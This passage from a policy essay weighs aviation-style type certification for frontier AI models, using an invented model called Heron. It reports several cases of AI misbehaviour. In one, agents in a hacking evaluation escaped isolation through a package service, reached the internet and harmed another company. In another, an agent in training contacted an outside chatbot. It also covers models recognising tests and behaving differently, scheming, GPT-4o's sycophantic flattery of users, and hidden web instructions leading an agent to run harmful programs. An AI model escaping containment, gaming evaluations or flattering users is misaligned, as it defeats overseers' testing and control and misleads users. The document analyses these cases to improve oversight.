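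A requirement can easily pass some of these tests, but passing all three is very hard. "The model must not help anyone commit a serious computer crime" covers everything a regulator might worry about in hacking, but no experiment could show that a model meets it. "The model must refuse at least 99% of these 500 requests for attack code" is specific, and a laboratory could check it in an afternoon, but it doesn't cover any other requests. Salvador warns that very specific requirements can give an illusion of safety for this reason.

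Adding requirements improves coverage but makes the overall result less reliable. Suppose the basis contains 200 requirements, and each test has a 1% chance of wrongly failing a good model. If the errors are independent, a good model has only a 13% chance of passing all 200. Developers would demand retests, and with enough retests a bad model will eventually pass some tests by luck. The rules for airliners contain thousands of detailed conditions, and they work because measurements of climb or emergency lighting are rarely wrong.

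Even a very long list might miss the harm that matters. Salvador gives three reasons:

- The technology is young, so some of its harms will surprise everyone.
- Regulators tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst thing that can happen, which he calls the Lucretius problem.
- Dangers can combine. Heron might pass one test for reading web pages and another for running programs, yet do serious damage when a web page contains hidden instructions to run a harmful program.

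Aviation has had the same trouble, and many of its rules exist because of a particular crash. Salvador suggests that the first certification bases for AI should rely more on broad principles, and that regulators should replace these with precise rules as they learn. This is sensible, but it would give officials a lot of discretion in the early years, when companies would know least about what they had to prove.

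### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has a numerical limit for acceptable risk. Under the FAA's guidance on aircraft systems, advisory circular 25.1309, each possible catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators based this limit on a rough calculation. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failed systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

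Nobody could confirm that figure by flying the aircraft. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing in any one hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The probability of *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set this probability at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

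The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 5,000 flight hours without a failure, a generous test programme, the rate could still be as high as one failure in about 1,700 hours. Showing that the rate is below one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

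Engineers get around this by analysing the parts. Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems and can land with any one of them. If each fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Showing that one system fails no more than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, which is feasible for a manufacturer.

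The calculation is reliable only if the failures are independent. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems at once. The aircraft crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, and more than 100 people died.

Software is worse in this respect because three copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Companies can have separate teams write each version, but when Knight and Leveson (1986) tested 27 separately written versions of a program, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed that confirming the independence of such versions would take about as much testing as confirming the reliability of the whole system. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood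 and Strigini, 1993) showed that if all anyone knows about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing.

Regulators therefore assign each piece of software a level instead of asking for the probability of a mistake. The levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety, and regulators require more checking at the higher levels. The usual standard has 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. Aviation has never applied its one-in-a-billion target to software mistakes, although some people want AI companies to meet that target.

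### A rare harmful answer

Suppose Northfield, Heron's developer, runs a million test conversations and finds no dangerous answers. By the 3/*n* rule, it can be 95% confident that Heron gives fewer than three dangerous answers per million conversations. If the public has 100 million conversations with Heron every day, Heron could still give up to 300 dangerous answers a day. To show that Heron would give fewer than one a year on average, Northfield would need about 110 billion clean test conversations. It would also need software to read them, and if that software missed half of the dangerous answers, Northfield would need twice as many test conversations.

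Those figures apply only if real conversations resemble the tests. That is a reasonable assumption for people who want help with homework, but not for people looking for a dangerous answer. Suppose one wording in a billion gets past Heron's safeguards and works every time. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including it. But an attacker doesn't choose wordings at random. Unlike a bird that hits an aircraft, he looks for weak points. He can see which requests nearly worked, change them and try again. Once he finds the wording, he can use it a thousand times and post it online. The rate of dangerous answers then depends on who is using Heron and how hard they try, and no number of random tests can measure that.

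Aviation regulators handle deliberate attacks differently from accidents. After the hijackings of September 11, 2001, the FAA required stronger cockpit doors on airliners. Under section 25.795 of its rules, the door must withstand an impact of 300 joules and a steady pull of 250 pounds on the handle, regardless of how likely a hijacking is. An AI regulator could likewise require a safeguard to resist a specified amount of effort by an attacker.

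### Neural networks in aircraft

The FAA and EASA already face a smaller version of the problem of certifying AI, because manufacturers want to put neural networks in aircraft. Engineers normally break a general requirement into detailed ones and trace each to the code that meets it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that they can't do this with a trained network, because it may consist of thousands of weights used in simple arithmetic, and nobody can match a particular weight to a requirement. It may also be impossible to list the ways the network can fail, and the analysis of parts begins with that list.

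One of the standard checks on software also stops working. Testers of conventional software make sure their tests exercise every part of the code. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aircraft and equipment makers, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that any input to a neural network exercises all of its neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

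Both agencies have responded by limiting what they will consider. The FAA is starting with networks that stay fixed after training, in jobs where a failure would do little harm, and treats networks that keep learning in flight as a subject for research. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks that learned from labelled examples before installation, and none in systems at level A or B. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that the industry standard they are drafting has the same limits. Britain's military regulator, the MAA (2025), likewise recommends that early models stay fixed and work only within a defined operational design domain, the set of conditions the designers planned for, which is the equivalent of an aircraft's envelope.

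Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, took one of the first projects through this process, a small network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function because a pilot can ignore a bad suggestion. It gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions and its training data, along with test results. The FAA then agreed in writing on a means of compliance, so Collins knows what evidence would satisfy the rules.

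Bezzecchi and colleagues expected Europe's first formal approvals of AI systems by the end of 2025. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first might be for systems that warn pilots when they are about to overrun a runway. EASA's September 2026 account of its recent work lists guidance and research but no approved system.

EASA's general rules are still a draft. The agency published them in November 2025 for systems that assist people or work alongside them, and by September 2026 it had not yet responded to public comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the rules to particular parts of aviation. The draft leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026 the agency also proposed guidance on reinforcement learning, in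 which a system learns by trial and error, and on operations with no human present (EASA, 2026).

The runway study suggests what approval at level A might involve. In FAA-sponsored work, Paul and colleagues put three cameras on the aircraft, each with its own neural network. A filter in front of each network rejects images unlike the network's training images, and a separate computer compares the three results. The network they examined is tiny by the standards of frontier AI. It takes an 8-by-16-pixel image and produces two numbers, the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose. It was trained on about 179,000 simulated images of a single runway. Even so, its average error was at least four times as large at night as in any other condition they tested.

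Using three networks helps only if they don't make the same mistakes, and networks trained on the same images may well do so. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 landings. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion landings. But if a condition that comes up once in 10,000 landings makes all three fail, the system will fail at least that often. Filters add another risk, because if all three reject their images, the aircraft has no steering information, which Paul and colleagues also classify as catastrophic. Heron can refuse a suspicious request more safely, because the worst result is usually an annoyed customer.

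A frontier model would not meet the agencies' starting conditions. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, the models have no defined operating domain, and some of their possible failures are catastrophic. Aviation has not yet worked out how to apply its methods to a small neural network in a critical job, which weakens the idea that an AI regulator could borrow them. Approval of frontier models may still be possible. The agencies can be strict because conventional software already does most of the jobs in a cockpit, while nobody has a conventional substitute for a general-purpose model.

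### Four possible bases

A regulator could still write requirements for Heron in at least four ways. The sample requirements below are invented. The first two use the 32-step attack on a corporate network that Britain's AI Security Institute used to test Mythos.

| Basis | Sample requirement |
|---|---|
| Limits on dangerous capabilities | With its safeguards removed and the best available tools, Heron must fail the 32-step attack in all of 20 attempts. |
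| Adequate safeguards | If Heron can complete the attack, ten experienced testers with ordinary customer accounts and 100 hours each must all fail to make it do so. |
| Deployment categories | A model approved for a public website must not run programs on outside computers or let customers fine-tune it. |
| A stated level of risk | A safety case must show that Heron adds less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. |

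The capability limit is specific and the experiment is easy to describe, but twenty attempts are too few. If Heron fails all of them, its true success rate could still be about 14%, and an attacker who made 30 attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. Northfield could pay for 300 attempts, which would lower that 14% to 1% if Heron failed them all. More seriously, the requirement bans a skill defenders need. Mythos would presumably have failed it, so Anthropic could not have shared the model even with the organisations that used it to repair their own software. A capability limit makes most sense for open-weight models, which people can run without external safeguards.

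The safeguard requirement would let Northfield release a more capable model, and it resembles the rule for cockpit doors. Its weakness is that it assumes too little effort from attackers. The ten testers would spend 1,000 hours in total, but if 10,000 customers each spent an hour attacking Heron on the day of its release, they would spend ten times as long. Heron's safeguards also have to hold for months against attackers who share their methods, whereas a cockpit door has to hold only until the crew can respond or land. The regulator should therefore also require Northfield to detect a successful attack and fix the vulnerability within a set time, and could check this with an unannounced attack of its own.

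Models could be certified by deployment category, much as aviation has separate rules for large aeroplanes and large helicopters. Salvador would distinguish open-weight release, access through a developer's interface, limited release, internal use and military use. An inspector could easily check the sample requirement, but it would do little to stop an attack, since a user could copy Heron's commands from the website and run them himself. A more private setting is not always safer either, as the cyberattacks of summer 2026 showed. Categories are more useful for deciding which other requirements apply and what the testers may do.

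Only the stated level of risk could cover every route to disaster, including those nobody has thought of. It is also by far the hardest to demonstrate. Salvador describes a proposal to give each claim in a safety case a probability and combine them. Suppose Heron's case depends on 20 independent claims, and Northfield is 99.7% sure of each. The chance that at least one is false is then about 6%. To reduce that chance to 1 in 100,000, Northfield would have to be 99.99995% sure of every claim. A false claim wouldn't necessarily lead to a catastrophe, so the real risk could be much lower, but Northfield would have to estimate how much lower with no record of past catastrophes to work from.

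The FAA requires that the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast in a commercial space launch not exceed 0.0001. Engineers can estimate where the debris would fall and how many people live there. Salvador doesn't think AI developers can be nearly as precise. He mentions that other industries instead reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", provided it is not clearly unacceptable to begin with. This avoids false precision but leaves the regulator to decide what is reasonable.

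A safety case would be worth having even without a number. Northfield would have to write down its assumptions, such as that attackers won't split a task across several accounts, and a reviewer could then challenge them. Boeing's safety assessment for the 787 battery did not state its key assumption.

The most workable basis would probably combine parts of all four. The regulator would first test what Heron can do without safeguards, and would require strong safeguards only for the dangerous skills it found. The type of release would determine how much access the testers had. The developer would explain in the safety case why the tests were sufficient, but would not have to reach a particular number.

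Such a basis would work better for some of the four risks in Anthropic's framework than for others. Hacking is the easiest to test, because testers can build a network and see whether a model breaks into it. They can't release a pathogen to see whether a model's instructions work, so they would have to rely on indirect evidence. Loss of control has no agreed test that a dangerous model would fail. A certificate for Heron should therefore list the dangers the regulator tested for, much as the FDA's authorisation of the eye-disease software stated which patients it covered.

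## Whether current tests can support a finding of safety

A certificate that lists the dangers the regulator tested for is only as reliable as the tests. Suppose the regulator and Northfield agree that Heron, without its safeguards, must fail the 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Heron fails every attempt. Heron may be unable to carry out the attack, but it's also possible that the testers used it badly, that it recognised the test and behaved differently, or that the practice network is a poor guide to real ones. These problems can arise whoever runs the test.

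The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that reliable testing before release had become harder. This is partly because models more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

### Ability that testers miss

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model. Testers have to write good instructions, give the model suitable tools and let it try more than once. In December 2024 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that AI agents could solve 95% of a set of hacking exercises for high-school students. Researchers had published scores of 29% and 72% earlier that year. Newer models probably explain part of the gain, but Palisade's methods were simple. A regulator who had treated 29% as the limit of what AI agents could do would have been badly wrong within months.

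The result also depends on how many copies of a model work on the task. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Testers who try the 32-step attack with a single agent could miss what 10,000 agents could do together.

More testing can quickly change a developer's view of its own model. In August 2026, OpenAI thought its Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that by September 1, after further evaluations, the company had concluded that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

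Testers can also fail to foresee how a model will approach a task. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations. The agents being tested were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. They exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service that supplied software packages, and they reached the internet through the same service. The test revealed an ability that its designers had not planned to measure, and it harmed another company in the process.

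A regulator could reduce this problem by asking for results at several levels of effort. If Heron's score is still rising when the testers run out of time or money, the last score is a minimum estimate of what Heron can do. If ten times the effort adds almost nothing, the regulator has better grounds for thinking the score is near Heron's limit, though a new testing method could still raise it.

### Models that recognise a test

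Tests often look artificial. The company in the scenario may have only three employees, or the password may be in the first file the model opens. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell when they are being tested. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which.

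The researchers scored each model by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time, scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people. The models were better at recognizing tests in transcripts where an AI agent used tools, which is a problem for regulators because many of the most serious dangers involve agents.

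Recognising a test matters if it changes how the model behaves, and a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, suggests that it may. They trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that this cut scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. However, OpenAI and Apollo found that awareness of being tested made the models misbehave less, and they couldn't rule out that this accounted for part of the improvement.

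Car regulators have had a similar problem. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but an AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

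The equivalent of a road test is to test a model on realistic work. Before OpenAI lets staff use a new model outside its isolated research systems, it replays records of past work in Codex, its programming tool, to see how the new model behaves. Researchers can also suppress internal patterns linked to recognising tests. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Both methods help, but neither can prove that a model has failed to notice a test, because the model may recognise one without mentioning it and researchers may not have found all the relevant patterns.

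This matters most for requirements about how a model behaves, such as never deceiving its users. It matters less for requirements about what people can make a model do, because testers try to get the same bad behaviour out of it that a real attacker would.

### What happened in a real laboratory

The best evidence on whether test scores predict harm comes from biology. By mid-2025, the leading models were outscoring experts on written tests about laboratory methods. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this ability helped beginners do laboratory work.

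Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

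The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Specialists and expert forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The participants' difficulties help explain the gap between the written test results and the laboratory results. The models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences, and beginners often couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

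A regulator who relied on the written tests would probably have overestimated the danger from beginners. But the trial doesn't show that the models were safe either. For 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the stage. The AI group also did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the other group. Hong and colleagues later combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

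So few people completed the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. By a rough calculation, raising that chance to 80% would take about 300 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

The trial also tested only beginners. AI might help a trained biologist much more, because a biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. The trial ended in August 2025, and by the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had released newer models than the ones tested. A regulator could not wait that long before every release, but it could use such trials to check which of its quicker tests are reliable.

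Those quicker tests go out of date too. *MMLU* is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and no model trained before 2020 did much better than guessing on it. By 2024 the best model scored 90%, about the same as human experts, according to *Certified Safe*. Once all new models score near the top, a regulator can't use the test to tell them apart.

### Why a flight test tells engineers more

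Test pilots can't fly every combination of weight, speed and altitude either. They don't need to, because physics connects the combinations they fly with the ones they don't. Take an aircraft's stall speed, the slowest speed at which its wings can hold it up. In steady, level flight, it is approximately

*v* = √(2*W* / (*ρSC*))

where *W* is the aircraft's weight, *ρ* the density of the air, *S* the wing area and *C* the most lift the wing's shape can produce, expressed as a coefficient. If *ρ*, *S* and *C* stay the same, the stall speed rises with the square root of the weight. Suppose an aircraft stalls at 120 knots. At a weight 21% higher, it should stall at about 132 knots, because the square root of 1.21 is 1.1.

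The real calculation has corrections, so pilots check the prediction at several weights. If they measure 140 knots instead of 132, the engineers know they have misunderstood something and can investigate before going further. Engineers can still extrapolate wrongly, as they did with the 787 battery, but investigators could explain that failure by repeating the test at a higher temperature.

AI testers have no equation that predicts a model's response to one wording of a request from its response to another. Scaling laws come closest, but they predict a model's average error much better than any particular skill. A theory of how the weights produce behaviour would be more useful. If researchers could find the mechanism that makes Heron refuse dangerous requests, and show when it switches off, they could predict how Heron would answer requests they had never tried. Interpretability, the study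 of what happens inside a model, aims to explain behaviour this way but can't yet do so reliably for a whole frontier model.

For now, testers can extrapolate from easy tasks to hard ones. If Heron can't complete a simple step that every serious attack requires, even with expert help, it probably can't carry one out. This is a sensible way to clear weak models, and METR, an independent evaluator, relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Such extrapolation is less reliable than the equation for stall speed because a model may fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. It also stops working once a model can do the dangerous task, as Astra apparently can.

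### Safety cases as a way to show compliance

If no single test is enough, a developer could combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. British nuclear regulation formally introduced them in 1965, and by 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had one in a standard diagram format, according to Feakins and colleagues.

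The diagram is a tree that runs from the main claim down to the evidence. A short, invented one for Heron might look like this:

- Heron, as offered on Northfield's website, does not create an unacceptable risk of serious attacks on company networks.
  - Heron does not attack networks on its own initiative.
    - Evidence: Northfield replayed 50,000 past work sessions and found no unauthorised access.
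  - Criminals cannot get Heron to carry out an attack without great effort.
    - Evidence: ten experienced testers tried for 1,000 hours in total and failed.
  - If a criminal does succeed, Northfield will stop the attack before it causes serious damage.
    - Evidence: in 20 unannounced drills, Northfield cut off the attacker within an hour.

A reviewer can now see three weaknesses in the case. The replayed sessions prove little if Heron detected that they were tests. The value of the 1,000 hours of testing depends on the testers' skill. The case also includes no argument that an hour would be fast enough, and an attacker might steal a company's files in ten minutes. Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap in a published AI example, which had no argument linking its evidence to its claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

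Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection to how AI researchers use safety cases. In most AI safety cases, the argument is that a finished model is safe because nobody found a serious problem in it. Aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, they write, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Their own tree covers two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. For each, it sets out what the developer did during development, at release and afterwards. Northfield's case would therefore need evidence about how it trained Heron, such as what data it left out and why.

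This is good advice, but AI developers have fewer design decisions they can cite as evidence of safety. An aircraft designer can add a third hydraulic system and calculate the benefit. Northfield can remove material about hacking from the training data, but it still has to test Heron to find out how much difference that made.

Safety cases don't fit neatly into type certification, which usually checks a product against specific requirements. Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety case arguments into fixed rules, because the method is meant to let developers choose the argument that suits their system. A regulator that accepted safety cases would therefore need staff who could judge unfamiliar arguments. Without them, it might end up with what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision someone has already made.

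### OpenAI's version

OpenAI moved towards safety cases after the July attack. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as aviation's would be difficult.

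卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's internal review. Another staff member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. The documents also have to cover whether a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. OpenAI was already putting these guidelines into practice internally when it published them.

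OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out layers of safeguards, such as isolation and monitoring, from training to release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to the public. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or hold back the release.

An incident on September 20 shows how a reviewer might use real events to test a safety case. An OpenAI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the job, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but that would have saved little time in September, when most of the delay came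 before the job was stopped. OpenAI has also added an automatic stop for when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which addresses the delay more directly.

The dissent report would be worth copying in an approval system, because it makes somebody responsible for identifying the flaw. But OpenAI's reviewers all work for OpenAI. In aviation's terms, the company has improved how it shows that a model is safe, but it still makes the finding of safety itself.

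### Too early, or the way to get better tests

Critics can reasonably conclude that approval is premature. A regulator with unreliable tests would either approve models on weak evidence or refuse harmless ones. Fixed tests might also become less reliable with use. If Heron's release depended on a fixed set of questions, Northfield would have a strong reason to train Heron to answer them, and a higher score might then be little evidence that Heron was safe.

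Supporters reply that developers have had too little reason to build better tests. Carpenter and Ezell explain that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the experiments before the decision, which companies run because the regulator can reject the drug. AI has nothing comparable. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of its kind, and no law required it. A trial with 600 people would cost a frontier developer a small fraction of what it spends on training, and the developer would probably pay for one if a release depended on the result.

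The history of medicine supports this only in part. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA took much of its approach to phased testing from cancer research, especially at the National Cancer Institute. AI regulators may also need to take their methods from outside research. Money and a legal duty could produce larger biology trials and more realistic hacking tests fairly quickly. They are less likely to solve the problem of models recognising when they are being tested, which needs scientific progress that companies can't simply buy. Governments would have to fund some of that research themselves.

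A regulator can also be useful before good tests exist. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, received an application to sell thalidomide in the United States. She found the evidence of its safety inadequate and kept asking for more. Her early concerns included reports of nerve damage, and doctors didn't establish the link with birth defects until late 1961. She could keep the drug off the market without a test for birth defects because the company had to show that it was safe.

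The same rule, applied strictly, could block every frontier model, since no developer can yet prove that its model is safe. The regulator would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, which could depend on whether it could reverse an approval. It might accept incomplete evidence for offering Heron on a website, but demand much stronger evidence before letting anyone download the weights.

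## Fixed designs and models that keep changing

If the regulator approved Heron for Northfield's website, the approval would cover the version it had examined. Northfield might want to change that version a week later. Aviation law deals with this by requiring manufacturers to keep a design unchanged during the tests and get approval for later changes.

### How aviation freezes a design

The FAA certifies a type design, which US federal regulations (eCFR) define as the drawings and specifications that describe the product, plus information on dimensions, materials and manufacturing processes. This record must be complete enough for someone to judge whether a later aircraft is airworthy by comparing it with the record. The certificate also includes the operating limitations and the regulations that the design met.

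Before the FAA tests an aircraft or a part, the manufacturer must show that it matches the type design. Nobody may then change it before the test without the FAA's agreement. Otherwise the test result might not apply to the product that is eventually built. GS Yuasa's nail test for the 787's battery had this problem, because the battery it tested differed from the final design.

After the FAA approves a design, the manufacturer has to classify each change to it, including software changes. The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. The FAA can approve minor changes under an agreed method before it sees any data on them. Every other change is major, and the manufacturer must show that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules. If a change is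 so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine almost the whole aircraft, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

The FAA can also force a change through an airworthiness directive. If the directive calls for a redesign, the manufacturer submits the new design for approval and then gives the details to everyone who operates the aircraft.

### A bad update on the A320

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots and briefly lost altitude. On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. EASA traced the weakness to a software update in one of the onboard computers. The update was already installed on certified aircraft, so it had presumably been approved through the normal process for changes.

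EASA issued an emergency directive on the day of Airbus's announcement, and the FAA did the same. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) required US operators to modify or replace the affected computers before further flight. The agency skipped the usual public comment period because a malfunction could put more stress on an aircraft than its structure can bear. It estimated that about 550 American aircraft might need the work, at three hours each.

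About 6,000 aircraft worldwide were affected. On the newer ones, the repair essentially reversed the recent update and took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). EASA later consulted the public before replacing the emergency directive with one that offered other ways to comply.

### What can change under one model name

An AI developer can change a great deal without giving its model a new name.

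| Part of the product | Example of a change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning on users' ratings | Almost any behaviour can shift |
| System prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation | Telling the model to be less agreeable | Different tone, advice and refusals |
| Safeguards | Loosening a filter | More harmful requests get through |
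| Tools | Letting the model run programs | The model can act as well as answer |
| Surrounding software | Trying a task many times and keeping the best result | Greater ability from the same weights |

The last row matters because a model's performance can change even when its weights don't. *Certified Safe* gives the example of chain of thought, a technique in which users prompt a model to reason in steps. It immediately improved the performance of every sufficiently capable model without any change to the weights. A regulator that approved only the weights would miss this, along with every change to the prompt, safeguards and tools.

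### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. Over the next year it made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025 one update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

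The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. During reinforcement learning, reward signals score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

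OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, and the automated tests generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it, a decision the company later called wrong.

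The trial with users was unlikely to expose this fault because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up rating that the training had rewarded. A model that had learned to please people would tend to score well.

OpenAI started the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was fully in use for only about three days before OpenAI began to withdraw it. The A320 directives, by comparison, came four weeks after the JetBlue incident. Reversing an update is much easier when the product runs on its developer's own computers.

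OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. Under a rule like aviation's, OpenAI would probably have called the change minor, and the regulator might never have looked at it. A full review might not have helped unless the regulator had run its own test for sycophancy or taken the expert testers more seriously than OpenAI did. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will let such problems block a launch.

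### Review times and release times

Anthropic's releases in 2026 came much closer together than the one to two years Salvador assumed. About two months separated Mythos and Fable, and about five months separated Fable and version 5.2. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o came about ten weeks apart on average.

The table below shows the length of two possible reviews as a share of the time between releases. Thirty days is the most time the June 2026 executive order gives the government with a model. It is also about the longest the FDA takes to review an application to start a phase of human drug trials, according to *Certified Safe*.

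| Releases | Days between releases | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 730 | 4% | 12% |
| One a year | 365 | 8% | 25% |
| Five a year | 73 | 41% | 123% |
| Twelve a year | 30 | 99% | 296% |

At the pace of releases Salvador expected, even a 90-day review looks tolerable. But if a developer releases five versions a year, or one every 73 days, a 30-day review delays each version by a month and occupies the regulator for 150 days of the year. With a 90-day review, the developer finishes its next version 17 days before it gets a decision on the previous one.

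The regulator could examine the two versions at the same time, in which case users would still get five a year, each three months late. If it had only one team for each developer, it could finish just four reviews a year and a queue would form. The first version would wait 90 days, and each later version would wait 17 days longer than the one before:

wait for version *k* = 90 + 17(*k* − 1) days

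The fifth version would wait 158 days and the tenth 243. In practice, the developer would skip some versions or combine changes into one submission. That would be bad for safety, because it is harder to find the cause of a problem when many changes arrive at once.

The Boeing 787 took almost eight and a half years from application to certificate, though Boeing spent most of that time developing the aircraft. This developer would have released 42 versions in the same period. The 787's certificate has now been in force for more than 15 years. Aircraft type certificates have no expiry date, so a manufacturer can spread the cost of a slow approval over decades of sales. An AI developer that waited 90 days for permission to sell a model for 73 days would have far less time to recover that cost. A full review of every version is therefore not feasible, but a 30-day review of the occasional major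 model might be.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, American law has let the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

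The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. This table uses two invented examples, one for software that looks for eye disease in photographs and one for Heron.

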